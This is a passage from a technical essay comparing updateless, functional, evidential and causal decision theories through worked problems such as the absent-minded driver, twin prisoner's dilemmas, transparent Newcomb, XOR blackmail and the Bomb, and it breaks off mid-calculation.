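The average payoff is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Out of 900 drivers with this policy, about 300 take the first turning and get 0, 200 take the second and get 4, and 400 drive past both and get 1. The total is 1,200, or 4/3 each. The drivers need to randomise only because they are absentminded. In *What You Earn from What You Learn*, Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) note that if no agent can enter the same information set twice in one run of the game, at least one of the best policies doesn't randomise.

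A driver who remembered passing the first turning would always get home and receive 4, three times the 4/3 that forgetful UDT agents average. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde et al., 2024) calls this ratio the *value of recall*. The proof needs its fourth assumption because almost any procedure with a good memory would do better than forgetful UDT agents.

The driver became famous because he seems to change his mind for no reason. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, first consider a driver who cannot randomise and plans to continue. On reaching a turning, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting is then worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, more than the 1 he gets by continuing. Discussing their work, Battigalli (1997) stresses that the driver's preferences over outcomes have not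 changed, yet he may no longer want to follow the plan that was best in advance. But if he concludes that he would have exited at the first turning, he must be at the first turning now and should continue.

Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that the considerations at the turning differ from those at the planning stage but deny any inconsistency. The case of a driver who continues with probability 2/3 supports them. Of 900 such drivers, all reach the first turning and 600 reach the second, so 3/5 of the 1,500 arrivals are at the first and 2/5 are at the second. Suppose the driver takes these as his probabilities and assumes that he will keep to his policy at any other turning. Exiting now is worth 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. If he continues from the first turning, he reaches the second, where his policy is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. If he continues from the second, he gets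 1. Continuing is therefore also worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5, so he has no reason to depart from his plan.

The average per driver is 4/3, but a driver's expectation at a turning is 8/5 because drivers who reach the second turning count twice in it, once for each arrival.

### EDT and CDT agents who forget

That calculation followed CDT, since the driver considered changing one action and left his other choices alone. An EDT agent would treat his current choice as evidence that he chooses the same way at the other turning. If he also uses the same probabilities, the only policy he is content to follow is continuing with probability 4/9, which averages 32/27, or about 1.19. In effect, he counts the second turning twice, once in his beliefs and again in what he thinks his choice affects.

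*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) therefore pairs each decision theory with its own rule for beliefs. CDT agents use *generalised thirding*, which gives each position in an information set a probability proportional to how often the agent visits it. EDT agents use *generalised double halving*, which excludes every course of events that never enters the information set and rescales the original probabilities of the rest. The names come from rival answers to the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about an agent who forgets having woken up before. With double halving, the EDT driver again maximises 4*p* − 3*p*², so he continues with probability 2/3.

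A policy is an *equilibrium* for agents of a given kind if they don't want to depart from it at any information set they reach. An EDT agent considers changing what she does throughout the information set, and a CDT agent considers changing one action on one visit. The best policy on the prior is an equilibrium for both. The EDT agent's change would turn it into another policy, and no other policy has a higher V. For the CDT agent, Tewolde and colleagues show that the expected utility of an action, multiplied by how often she visits the information set, is the slope of V as that action becomes more probable. At a maximum, no small shift of probability between actions can increase V, so she has no better action.

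The same reasoning applies to predictors who simulate the agent. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) proves that a CDT agent with thirder beliefs could always follow the policy with the highest prior expected utility, provided that every choice in the problem, including any inside a predictor, comes directly from the policy. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate simulation, an agent who can't tell whether she is the simulation assigns probability ½ to each possibility. If she is the simulation, one-boxing adds $980,000 to the expected contents of box B. If she is real, it costs her $1,000. She therefore takes one box, provided that she would care about the real agent's money even if she were the simulation. A CDT agent who is sure that she is real still takes both boxes. The agent who is unsure would also pay in counterfactual mugging, for similar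 reasons.

The best policy on the prior is also the best EDT equilibrium and the best CDT equilibrium (Berker et al., 2024). EDT and CDT agents who follow it get the same average utility as UDT agents, but a much worse policy can also be an equilibrium for them.

*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2024) gives a simple example. An agent chooses left or right twice, and at the second choice she has forgotten the first. Her utility is 2 if she chooses right both times, 1 if she chooses left both times, and 0 if she chooses one of each. If she expects to go left at the other choice, going left now is best, so "left, left" is an equilibrium for both EDT and CDT agents. They would have no reason to switch even if choosing right twice gave a utility of a million. A population in this equilibrium averages 1, while UDT agents average 2.

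CDT agents can keep following a poor policy that EDT agents would abandon. Suppose a driver gets 6 for passing two turnings and taking the third, and nothing otherwise. If he always exits, he gets nothing. A CDT driver who considers continuing just this once expects to exit at the next turning, which is also worth nothing, so he has no reason to change. An EDT driver considers continuing with probability ½ at every turning, which is worth 6 × ⅛ = 0.75, so he abandons the policy of always exiting. The best policy is to continue with probability 2/3, which is worth 8/9.

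Better memory does not always help. Berker and colleagues describe a game in which the only equilibrium for a forgetful agent is the best policy, worth 1. With perfect recall, she has a second equilibrium worth almost nothing, in which she never goes to a certain point because she plans to choose badly there. They rule this out by requiring the plan to be close to one that makes sense even if the agent has a tiny chance of taking every action. With perfect recall, only plans as good as the best policy meet this requirement.

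There is also a proven limit on how bad an EDT equilibrium can be in certain games. Suppose there is a target policy such that, whatever the agent's current plan, switching one information set at a time to the target gives her an average of at least λ times the best possible value minus μ times the value of that plan. Then every EDT equilibrium is worth at least λ/(1 + μ) of the best possible value. In games without such a policy, the average utility of a population of EDT agents can depend almost entirely on which equilibrium they reach.

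UDT agents avoid this problem only if they can find the best policy, which Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show is difficult in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*. With payoffs between 0 and 1, it is NP-complete even to tell whether some policy reaches a target value or every policy falls short by a fixed margin of less than ⅛. No known method solves all such problems in time polynomial in the size of the game. In tests on 61 problems, a commercial program that guarantees the best answer when it finishes finished only on tiny ones. Algorithms that repeatedly make small improvements found CDT equilibria in much larger problems, but these need not be the best policies. An agent who aims at UDT but can only search in this way might get the same average as a CDT agent.

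### When the frequencies differ from the prior

Even an agent who finds the best policy on her prior may do badly if the prior is wrong. Suppose UDT agents are certain that the coin in counterfactual mugging is fair, but it actually lands heads only 0.5% of the time. They still value paying at $4,950, so they pay. Their average is

0.005 × $10,000 − 0.995 × $100 = −$49.50

EDT and CDT agents refuse and average zero, so they do better than UDT agents. Only the second assumption fails. The problem is still fair, the average still covers everyone who enters, and the UDT agents have calculated correctly.

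Agents can have a somewhat inaccurate prior and still choose the best policy. Paying is better on average whenever the chance of heads is above 1 in 101, so agents who are certain that the chance is ½ choose correctly for nearly all possible values of the true chance.

Agents could also learn about the coin if their prior allowed for it. Suppose the prior gives a 50% chance that the coin is fair and a 50% chance that it lands heads 0.5% of the time, and that agents see a long record of earlier tosses before the predictor tosses it again. If the record settles which coin it is, and the predictor takes the record into account, the best policy is to pay if the coin is fair and refuse if it is biased. This policy has an expected value of $2,475 on the prior, compared with $2,450.25 for always paying. An agent who starts out certain that the coin is fair would pay regardless of the record.

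Demski's claim that UDT gets the highest expected value "with respect to its own prior" is true however wrong the prior is, so it differs from a claim about population averages. Demski removes this difference by stipulation, because he calculates expected utility with the probabilities used to construct the problem. The second assumption holds automatically if an agent's prior comes from the entry rule, but real agents have to get their priors from somewhere else.

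### What the prior may contain

Demski accepts that this is a real drawback. UDT defines an optimal procedure for each decision problem that meets his condition on beliefs, but it doesn't define a single procedure that is optimal for all of them, because the problem doesn't supply the prior and the procedure has to include one.

Counterfactual mugging can be played with a fair coin or with one that lands heads 0.5% of the time. Suppose an agent who has seen tails has beliefs only about her present situation and no record of the coin's odds. Her updated beliefs, available actions and preferences are then the same in both versions, so any rule that uses only these must give the same answer in both. Paying averages $4,950 with the fair coin and −$49.50 with the biased one, while refusing averages $0 with either. To pay in the first version and refuse in the second, she needs to know what the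 odds were before the toss.

CDT and EDT agents don't need this information, although CDT agents do need to know what causes what. Demski thinks UDT's extra requirement is a minor drawback if one already thinks of agents as having priors, as Bayesians often do. He thinks it is a bigger drawback if an agent's concepts can change from one decision to the next, since her original prior may not cover what she now has to decide. He suggests, as one remedy, letting agents keep their prior alongside their updated beliefs.

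He also says that one of the main philosophical questions for supporters of UDT is which mathematical truths the prior should include. Suppose the predictor replaces the coin with the trillionth decimal digit of the square root of 2. She asks for $100 if the digit is odd, and if it is even she pays $10,000 to anyone who would have paid her had it been odd. An agent whose prior treats odd and even as equally likely values paying at $4,950, as before. But if the digit is in fact odd, it is odd for everyone, and a population of payers averages −$100. An agent whose prior already included that fact would have refused and lost nothing.

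If the predictor used a different digit for each entrant, and about half of the digits were even, payers would again average about $4,950. So whether a prior of ½ matches the frequencies depends on which other digits count as instances of the same problem. The long-run frequency of heads settles whether ½ is the right prior for a coin, but nothing comparable settles it for a single fact of arithmetic.

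Including every mathematical truth in the prior would cause a different problem. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a version of UDT that maximises expected utility by evaluating each policy conditional on the agent's algorithm outputting that policy. A deterministic algorithm outputs only one policy, so this condition is false for all the others. If the prior contained enough mathematics to rule them out, they would have probability zero, and the agent couldn't calculate their expected utility. Plain EDT has the same problem with actions that an agent is certain she won't take. UDT agents therefore need a prior that leaves them uncertain about some logical facts, including what they will choose, and in 2015 there was no satisfactory theory of how to reason with that kind of uncertainty. Demski says that Yudkowsky and Soares concentrated on cases in which "expected utility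 according to the prior" is unclear for this reason. The proof doesn't apply in those cases, because V has no definite value for the policies being compared.

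## Where UDT and FDT choose differently

When a problem meets the four assumptions of the proof, FDT agents do worse than UDT agents only if they choose a policy that isn't the best one according to the prior. Whether they choose such a policy depends on how one interprets FDT. They can do worse if they update on what they have seen, or if they choose one output at a time. They may also do worse if the other agents reason almost, but not exactly, as they do.

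### Does an FDT agent update?

Yudkowsky and Soares begin their formal treatment with an equation, numbered 1, that covers EDT, CDT and FDT alike. The agent picks the action *a* that maximises

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*a* ↪ *o*; *x*) U(*o*)

summing over the possible outcomes *o*. The hooked arrow means "if she did *a*, the outcome would be *o*", and the three theories interpret it differently. The *x* is everything she has observed. Because it appears inside P, one could take the equation to mean that any agent, whichever theory she follows, first updates her probabilities on *x*. But in equation 4, which defines FDT, *x* appears only as an input to the agent's decision function. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games*, a post on LessWrong, points out that the two equations together leave it unclear whether FDT is fully updateless.

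In counterfactual mugging, an FDT agent who has updated on tails refuses to pay. She still thinks her output determines the prediction, but the prediction only matters on heads. A population of such agents averages $0, while a population of UDT agents averages $4,950.

MacDermott and colleagues treat updateful FDT as a theory in its own right. It uses CDT's formula, but in a model whose arrows include logical dependence. In ordinary FDT's model, an arrow runs from the agent's decision rule to her act. For updateful FDT, they suggest reversing this arrow, so that supposing a different act also changes the rule and everything that depends on it. Updateful FDT agents therefore still cooperate with their twins and take one box when box B is opaque. MacDermott and colleagues know of no earlier version in the literature, though they see some resemblance to a proposal by the philosopher Wolfgang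 Spohn.

Yudkowsky and Soares probably did not mean this theory. One of their arguments for FDT is that its followers never expect to lose by learning something, whereas an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold before a transparent Newcomb problem. An updateful FDT agent would pay for one too. If she wears a blindfold and the predictor knows it, she faces the ordinary Newcomb problem and averages $990,000. She averages $11,000 without it, so she would pay up to $979,000 for it.

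Their worked example is less careful than their argument. When their imaginary FDT agent, Fiona, sees that box B is full in the transparent Newcomb problem, the formula they print for her expected utility is conditioned on that observation. Taken literally, it would make two-boxing worth $1,001,000 and one-boxing $1,000,000, so she would two-box. But their arithmetic includes cases in which the box is empty, which the condition rules out. If we add that she would take both boxes on finding B empty, their arithmetic gives $990,010 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. They also write that "Fiona does not react to observations by conditioning her distribution," so the condition is evidently left over from the EDT and CDT calculations above it.

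FDT agents who apply equation 4 as written therefore pay in counterfactual mugging and average as much utility as UDT agents.

### Twins in different roles

An agent who doesn't update can still vary her output for only one observation. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* tries to show that this lowers FDT agents' utility in a *twin guard-inmate dilemma*. Somebody copies a deterministic agent and randomly makes one copy the guard and the other the inmate. Each learns her own role, and without communicating they play a prisoner's dilemma in which the guard always gets 1 more than the inmate would if they swapped moves.

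| Inmate | Guard | Inmate gets | Guard gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| cooperates | defects | −5 | 6 | 0.5 |
| defects | cooperates | 5 | −4 | 0.5 |
| defects | defects | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

In equation 4, the function's output on the observation "guard" and its output on "inmate" are separate variables. Neither depends on the other, since a function can return "cooperate" for one input and "defect" for the other. So when the guard considers acting differently, she holds the inmate's choice fixed. Defecting gets her 6 instead of 4 if the inmate cooperates, and 0 instead of −4 if the inmate defects, so she defects. The inmate reasons the same way and also defects. They average −0.5, whereas agents whose policy is to cooperate in either role average 3.5.

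Before the roles are drawn, anyone would rather be an agent of the second kind. Yudkowsky and Soares criticize CDT because, by CDT's own standards, an agent that follows it should switch to another procedure as soon as it can. The post applies the same test to FDT and concludes that an AI able to modify itself should use UDT or something like it.

An FDT agent might reply that the two outputs come from one computation, *C*, so a change in one is a sign of a change in the other. According to the post, equation 4 can't use this connection, because the *do* operator sets the guard's output directly and cuts every arrow leading into it. Changing the guard's output therefore has no effect on *C* or, through *C*, on the inmate's output.

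An evidential agent doesn't cut the arrow. Suppose she knows she is the guard and thinks her twin will make the same choice as her with probability *r*. Cooperating is then worth 4*r* − 4(1 − *r*), and defecting is worth 6(1 − *r*), so cooperating is better if *r* is above 5/7 (about 71%). The threshold is the same for the inmate. EDT agents whose *r* is above 5/7 will therefore cooperate in both roles and average 3.5, although they update on their roles and choose one action at a time.

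The post's case against FDT contains a mistake, however. The argument is meant to assume that the FDT agent doesn't update, but it counts only her payoff as the guard. An agent who hadn't updated on her role would still give herself a 50% chance of being the inmate. As the inmate she would face a guard who runs the same function, so the function's output on "guard" determines both what she does if she is the guard and what her twin does to her if she is the inmate. Her expected utility on the prior is therefore the figure in the last column of the table. If the function returns "cooperate" for the inmate, cooperating as the guard gives an expected utility of 3.5 and defecting gives 0.5. If it returns "defect", cooperating gives 0.5 and defecting gives −0.5. Cooperating is better either way, and the same holds for the inmate. Agents who follow equation 4 literally would both cooperate and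 average 3.5, as UDT agents do.

Choosing a whole policy wouldn't help agents who had updated on their roles. The best policy for somebody who cares only about the guard's payoff is "inmate cooperates, guard defects", so the guard defects. The best policy for the inmate is the reverse, so she defects too. With these payoffs, the loss comes from updating on one's role, not from varying one output at a time.

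That changes if the payoff for defecting against a cooperator rises from 5 to 13 for the inmate and from 6 to 14 for the guard. Mutual cooperation still averages 3.5 and mutual defection −0.5, but the average when exactly one of them cooperates is now 4.5. The best policies are therefore "inmate cooperates, guard defects" and "inmate defects, guard cooperates".

Suppose an action-level FDT agent doesn't update on her role and thinks the function returns "cooperate" for the other role with probability *q*. Cooperating is worth 3.5*q* + 4.5(1 − *q*), and defecting is worth 4.5*q* − 0.5(1 − *q*). She cooperates if *q* is below 5/6 and defects if it is above. If both twins start with the same *q*, they make the same choice and average either 3.5 or −0.5. They reach 4.5 only if their beliefs already distinguish the roles, for example if both are confident that inmates cooperate and guards defect.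 EDT agents who expect their twins to match them can't do better than 3.5. UDT agents compare all four policies, pick one of the best two and average 4.5.

Under "inmate cooperates, guard defects", that average combines a payoff of 14 for the guard with −5 for the inmate. An inmate who has just learned her role could raise her payoff to −1 by defecting. A UDT agent cooperates anyway, because the policy had an expected payoff of 4.5 before she knew her role.

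### From UDT 1.0 to UDT 1.1

The first version of UDT had the same fault, and Dai found it himself. His 2009 procedure, now called UDT 1.0, told an agent who observes *o* to return the action *a* that maximises

E(U | choice(*o*) = *a*)

with E taken over the prior. This is updateless, but it considers one output at a time. In a passage that *UDT1.01*, a later post on the Alignment Forum, reproduces, Dai explains that he had expected the best overall strategy to emerge from such choices by itself. He thought UDT 1.0's way of handling logical correlations between instances of an agent would take care of it. Then in February 2010 he found an apparent counterexample.

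Someone has just copied an agent and numbered the copies 1 and 2. Each copy knows her own number and must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different letters and nothing otherwise. Copy 1 considers what would happen if their shared decision function returned A or B on the input "1". Each letter is worth $5 if she thinks copy 2 is equally likely to choose either, and nothing if she thinks copy 2 will choose whatever she chooses. Either way the letters tie, and copy 2 faces the same tie. If they break ties alphabetically, both choose A and get nothing.

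UDT 1.1 agents compare four policies, two of which are worth $10: "A on 1, B on 2" and "B on 1, A on 2". These are tied as well, but now a shared tie-breaking rule helps. Both copies apply it to the same list and pick the same policy, so one chooses A and the other B.

UDT 1.0 agents could also succeed here if supposing A on "1" made them confident of B on "2". The definition of UDT 1.0 allows such a belief, because Dai leaves judging what each output would imply to a "mathematical intuition", and McAllister notes that Dai doesn't specify precisely how it works. But the agents have no more reason to expect B on "2" when they suppose A on "1" than when they suppose B on "1", so the designer would have to work out the best policy first and write it into the agents' beliefs.

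Dai's problem is a cleaner test than the guard-inmate dilemma because both copies want the same outcome. *UDT1.01* describes the versions of an agent in different situations as players in one large game. If they have updated, each cares only about her own branch, so in effect they have different utility functions, which is the problem for the guard and the inmate in the original version. If they haven't updated, they share a utility function but can still fail to coordinate. For example, a predictor who considers four situations with two actions in each can attach any payoffs to the sixteen combinations, so the best action in one situation may depend on what the agent would do in the other three.

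### The footnote

Action-level FDT agents do as badly as UDT 1.0 agents in Dai's problem. When copy 1 supposes a different output on "1", she holds the output on "2" fixed. If she considers both letters equally likely for that output, she faces the same tie as a UDT 1.0 agent.

In footnote 7, Yudkowsky and Soares state their preference for policy-level FDT and add that the difference matters in certain dilemmas with several agents, though not in any that their paper discusses. A commenter, Menotim, pointed out the footnote below the guard-inmate post and argued that FDT has no special problem here. Simpler versions of UDT and FDT share the fault, and the same change repairs both. The poster agreed and added a notice at the top of the post, but was disappointed that the paper's main formula left out such an important distinction.

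The change adds a node to the graph for the agent's whole policy, with arrows to her output on each observation. The node's possible values are all the combinations of outputs. The agent applies the *do* operator to this node, so she can suppose "A on 1, B on 2" in one step. She then gets $10 in Dai's problem and averages 4.5 in the guard-inmate dilemma with the higher payoffs, as a UDT 1.1 agent does.

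MacDermott and colleagues assume the repaired version of FDT in their table. They explain in a footnote that the published FDT selects an action for the current observation, that they treat it as selecting the whole decision rule for simplicity, and that selecting a single action is not the same as being updateful. The argument that UDT beats FDT because FDT chooses one output at a time therefore holds for equation 4 but not for the version of FDT its developers say they prefer.

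The repair requires much more computation, because an action-level agent compares only the outputs available for the observation she has made, whereas a policy-level agent has to compare every way of responding to every possible history. *UDT1.01* puts the number of policies at about |A| to the power of |O|ⁿ for an agent with |A| actions, |O| possible observations at each step and *n* steps. With two actions, two observations and ten steps, she might have to act after any of 1,023 histories, which gives 2 to the power of 1,023 policies, a number with 308 digits.

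No shortcut works for every problem either. For any policy, some possible environment rewards only that policy and punishes all others, so an agent that skips a policy might miss the only one that succeeds. *UDT1.01* concludes that further progress requires restricting the kinds of environment an agent faces. In practice, an agent built to follow either theory would have to search only some of its policies, and the tie between the theories holds only for ideal agents that can search them all.

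### Twins who are only similar

Limits on computation also raise a different difficulty for FDT. FDT agents cooperate in the twin prisoner's dilemma because both twins' choices depend on the same function. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma*, another LessWrong post, argues that actual agents would almost never share a function exactly, because they could only approximate the ideal theory. They would be running different functions if, for example, one estimated expected utilities by random sampling while the other used rules of thumb, or if one had more computing power.

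The post compares two versions of UDT and says that its argument also applies to FDT. In the standard version, an agent supposes a different output and changes only what logically depends on it. In the other, she conditions on the output and updates everything it is evidence about. In a graph with the ideal theory at the top and arrows leading down to each agent's approximation of it, an agent who intervenes on her own approximation changes nothing in her twin's. Like a CDT agent, she reasons that defecting adds $1,000 whatever her twin chooses, so she defects. An agent who conditions treats her own output as evidence about the ideal theory, and therefore about her twin's output.

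The second agent cooperates even if the twins are only slightly more likely to agree than to disagree. Suppose she gives each answer a probability of ½ of being what the ideal theory recommends, and each approximation returns the ideal answer 90% of the time, with independent errors. The twins then agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Conditional on cooperating, she expects 0.82 × $1,000,000 = $820,000. Conditional on defecting, she expects 0.82 × $1,000 + 0.18 × $1,001,000 = $181,000. She therefore cooperates, and would still do so if each approximation were right only 52% of the time.

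If both kinds of agent meet only near-copies of themselves and make no further mistakes, those that condition receive $1,000,000 on average and those that intervene receive $1,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares's treatment of the smoking lesion problem supports the first half of this argument. In their version, Fiona doesn't know whether she enjoys smoking. The two possible Fionas differ only in how much they value it, and Yudkowsky and Soares give each her own decision function. When one Fiona supposes that her function returns a different output, the probabilities for the other's output don't change. The names of FDT's variables include the agent's beliefs, goals and graph, so a small difference in any of these makes a separate variable, and nothing in equation 4 connects it to the original.

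Not every difference between two agents matters. Yudkowsky and Soares's two calculators may differ in design and still depend on the same sum. Likewise, two programs with different code could return the same choice for every input. The argument applies only to twins whose functions differ, and it relies partly on a strict definition of a difference. The post defines a decision theory as a complete table of what to do in every situation, so agents who disagree about one remote case have different theories. One objection is that both twins might follow the ideal theory exactly in simple cases such as the prisoner's dilemma. According to the post, they would then have to draw the boundary around the simple cases in exactly the same place.

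An FDT agent might also think there is some chance that her twin runs her exact function. According to the post, this is possible in principle, but the chance would be too small because there are so many ways to approximate a theory. Whether it is too small depends on the payoffs. With the sums that Yudkowsky and Soares use, cooperating gains $999,000 if the functions are identical and loses $1,000 if they are independent, so any chance above 1 in 1,000 is enough. If both players had the inmate's original payoffs from the guard-inmate dilemma, the chance would have to be at least 1 in 3, and as much as 1 in 2 if the agent expected an independent twin to defect. The post's argument is therefore much stronger with the inmate's payoffs than with the million-dollar ones.

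Agents who condition don't always cooperate either. If an agent is already certain that the ideal theory recommends cooperating, she learns nothing more about it from her own choice. With approximations that are right 90% of the time, her twin will cooperate with probability 0.9 whatever she does, so she gains $1,000 by defecting. But if she is only 99% certain, her twin's chance of cooperating is 89.9% if she cooperates and 83.3% if she defects, and the difference is worth about $66,000 to her. According to the post, an agent with very little computing power may fail to notice the correlation at all.

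The post considers whether agents who intervene could do better by deliberating as though they were the ideal theory, since approximations at least know that they are downstream of it. It finds that this leads back to defection. Each agent imagines that she is the ideal theory and that her opponent is an approximation. She expects the opponent to cooperate, because it also imagines that it is the ideal theory, playing against another copy of the ideal theory. The best response to an opponent who will cooperate regardless is to defect. Both agents reason this way, so both defect.

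A commenter objects that the post takes the rules for logical nodes too seriously. People add such nodes to a causal model to predict what will happen when they decide, and different people may reasonably draw different ones. On this view, an agent can draw a single node for "what agents like us do here" and intervene on that. Suppose each twin independently departs from this node's value 10% of the time. Setting the node to "cooperate" is then worth $900,100, compared with $100,900 for "defect", so the agent aims to cooperate.

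This would work, but it alters FDT much as the footnote does. The agent now intervenes upstream of her own output, which equation 4 doesn't allow. She also needs to know how similar another agent must be to share a node with her. FDT doesn't specify this, since it takes the graph as an input.

The same uncertainty affects Newcomb's problem. According to the post, FDT agents might take both boxes if the predictor is a good psychologist but has no model of the agent's approximation. They would then average $11,000 instead of $990,000, against a predictor with the same record of success.

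The obvious remedy is to have FDT agents condition too. In another footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares mention a version of FDT in which the agent maximises her expected utility conditional on her function returning *a*. They don't adopt it because they have no definition of conditional probability for false logical statements. Updateless EDT avoids this difficulty, and MacDermott and colleagues think it disagrees with FDT only about problems of doubtful coherence. But the twins in their prisoner's dilemma have identical source code. If the near-copy argument is right, the two theories also disagree about twins whose code differs slightly, which is a coherent problem.

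This gap doesn't always separate UDT from FDT. Dai intended UDT agents to condition on their choices, and on that reading they cooperate with near-copies, while FDT agents who follow equation 4 defect. If UDT agents intervene instead, as MacDermott and colleagues prefer to read UDT, they also defect and the averages are equal. Choosing whole policies doesn't change this result, because a near-copy's policy is as separate from the agent's policy as its individual outputs are from the agent's outputs.

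## Counting everyone who enters or only those who see the same thing

When FDT and UDT agents follow the same policy, they have the same average utility in every reference class. EDT agents often choose differently, and then their rank can depend on which agents are counted. In the three problems below, FDT and UDT agents have the higher *ex ante average*, the mean utility of everyone who enters the problem, whatever they later observe. EDT agents have the higher average among those who have made one particular observation.

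### Two transparent boxes

In the transparent Newcomb problem with a 99% accurate predictor, FDT and UDT agents who see $1 million in box B leave the $1,000 in box A, while EDT agents take both. Everyone who finds box B empty takes the $1,000.

| | FDT and UDT agents | EDT agents |
|---|---|---|
| See a full box | 99%, with $1,000,000 each | 1%, with $1,001,000 each |
| See an empty box | 1%, with $1,000 each | 99%, with $1,000 each |
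| Average over all entrants | $990,010 | $11,000 |

Among agents who see a full box, EDT agents get $1,000 more than FDT agents, while all agents who see an empty box get the same amount. Averaged over everyone who enters, however, FDT agents get $979,010 more than EDT agents.

Statisticians call this kind of reversal *Simpson's paradox*. Suppose hospital A cures 90% of its mild cases and 30% of its severe ones, while hospital B cures 80% and 20%. Hospital A is better for both kinds of patient. But if 90 of A's 100 patients are severe cases, and only 10 of B's 100 are, A cures 36 people and B cures 74. The overall figures depend on the mix of patients as well as on how well each hospital treats them.

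In the box problem, nearly all of the difference in average payoff comes from how many agents of each kind see a full box. For every 100 agents of each kind, 98 more FDT agents than EDT agents see a full box instead of an empty one, which raises the FDT average by 0.98 × $999,000 = $979,020. The one EDT agent in a hundred who sees a full box takes an extra $1,000, which raises the EDT average by $10. If half the agents of each kind saw a full box, EDT agents would average $501,000 and FDT agents $500,500.

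Anyone comparing the hospitals should correct for the mix of mild and severe cases, because the hospitals didn't determine how ill their patients were on arrival. But the number of full boxes is one result of the procedure the agents follow, because the predictor examines each agent and fills the box accordingly. A designer who corrected for it would be like a doctor who judged a vaccine only by how well infected people recover, ignoring how many infections it prevented.

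But an EDT agent in front of a full box is choosing an act, not designing a procedure. The money was there before she chose, and taking the other $1,000 can't cause it to disappear. Someone comparing her two acts would hold the contents of the box fixed, just as someone comparing hospitals would hold the severity of illness fixed. Whether to correct for the mix therefore depends on whether one is comparing procedures or acts. FDT's defenders don't accept that the two comparisons can differ here, because they think that supposing a different act means supposing a different output, and so a different prediction.

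EDT agents accept the ex ante average before they see the boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that both EDT and CDT agents would bind themselves to leave the $1,000 if they knew about the problem in advance. They stop ranking the options that way only when they see what the box contains.

The rankings can disagree even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance. FDT agents have the higher ex ante average as long as she is right more than about 50.03% of the time. If she is always right, no EDT agent sees a full box, so the average for EDT agents who see one is undefined and only the ranking over all entrants remains.

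### The termite letter

EDT and CDT agents choose alike with transparent boxes but differently in *XOR blackmail*, a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares take from earlier work by Soares and Fallenstein. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether the agent would pay $1,000 if she received a letter asking for it. The predictor sends the letter if, and only if, the house has no termites and the agent will pay, or it has termites and the agent won't pay ("XOR" means "exactly one of these two"). The letter explains this rule. For simplicity, the predictor never makes a mistake.

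An EDT agent who gets the letter pays because, given the letter, paying implies that her house is sound and she loses only $1,000, while refusing implies that she has termites and loses $1,000,000. FDT, UDT and CDT agents refuse, because paying doesn't affect whether they have termites.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't specify how common termites are. Suppose one house in a hundred has them, whichever procedure its owner follows. Of a hundred payers, ninety-nine have no termites, get the letter and lose $1,000. The other has termites, gets no letter and loses $1,000,000. Payers lose $10,990 on average. Of a hundred refusers, ninety-nine have no termites, get no letter and lose nothing. The other has termites, gets the letter and loses $1,000,000. Refusers lose $10,000 on average. The $990 difference is the average amount the blackmailer collects per payer.

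The letter goes only to payers whose houses are sound and refusers whose houses are infested. If we count only the people who get it, payers lose $1,000 each and refusers lose $1,000,000 each. EDT agents, who pay, therefore look $999,000 better off, even though paying does not prevent an infestation.

Among people who get no letter, the payers all have termites and the refusers all have sound houses, so refusers are $1,000,000 better off. Neither kind of agent is ahead in both groups, so this reversal differs slightly from the one found with the boxes. One can also group people by whether they have termites. Those with termites lose $1,000,000 whatever their procedure, and those without lose $1,000 if they are payers and nothing if they are refusers. Payers are never ahead in this grouping, which has to agree with the overall ranking because procedures affect only who gets letters, not how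 many houses have termites.

A fallible predictor makes the contrast smaller. If she is right 99% of the time about both kinds of agent, payers who get the letter lose about $1,102 on average. Refusers who get it lose $500,000 on average, because only half of them now have termites. Averaged over all entrants, payers lose $10,980.20 and refusers still lose $10,000.

The tickle defence keeps some EDT agents from being misled by other correlations by giving them more self-knowledge, but it doesn't help with this one. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an EDT agent pays even if she knows that she is going to pay. She refuses only if she is certain from the start that she will refuse, because she then can't condition on paying.

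An agent who follows updateless EDT refuses without any such help. She compares policies on the prior, conditioning on the policy but not on the letter:

E(U | policy = pay) = −0.99 × $1,000 − 0.01 × $1,000,000 = −$10,990

E(U | policy = refuse) = −0.01 × $1,000,000 = −$10,000

On the prior, the updateless agent's policy is no evidence about termites. The two are correlated only among people who have received the letter, and she never narrows her probabilities to those people. Updating is therefore necessary for the loss that EDT agents suffer here, but it isn't sufficient, since CDT agents update on the letter too and still refuse to pay. They hold the probability of termites fixed when they consider paying. An agent loses the $1,000 only if she both updates on the letter and treats her own act as evidence.

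### The bomb

In MacAskill's *Bomb*, from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the agent sees a bomb in Left and can pay $100 to take Right instead. The predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, has left a note saying that she expected the agent to take Right. MacAskill adds that the agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life ahead of her, and knows that nobody will ever predict her actions again. She therefore can't gain a reputation by taking Left or benefit from the same policy later.

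The averages below assume that the predictor simulated an agent who sees a bomb, since otherwise FDT and UDT agents would take Right as well. EDT and CDT agents take Right when they see the bomb, and FDT and UDT agents take Left. Anyone who sees no bomb takes Left, which is then free and harmless. Let *B* be the dollar value of the loss from burning to death. The ex ante averages are

A(Left on seeing a bomb) = −*B* × 10⁻²⁴

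A(Right on seeing a bomb) = −$100 × (1 − 10⁻²⁴)

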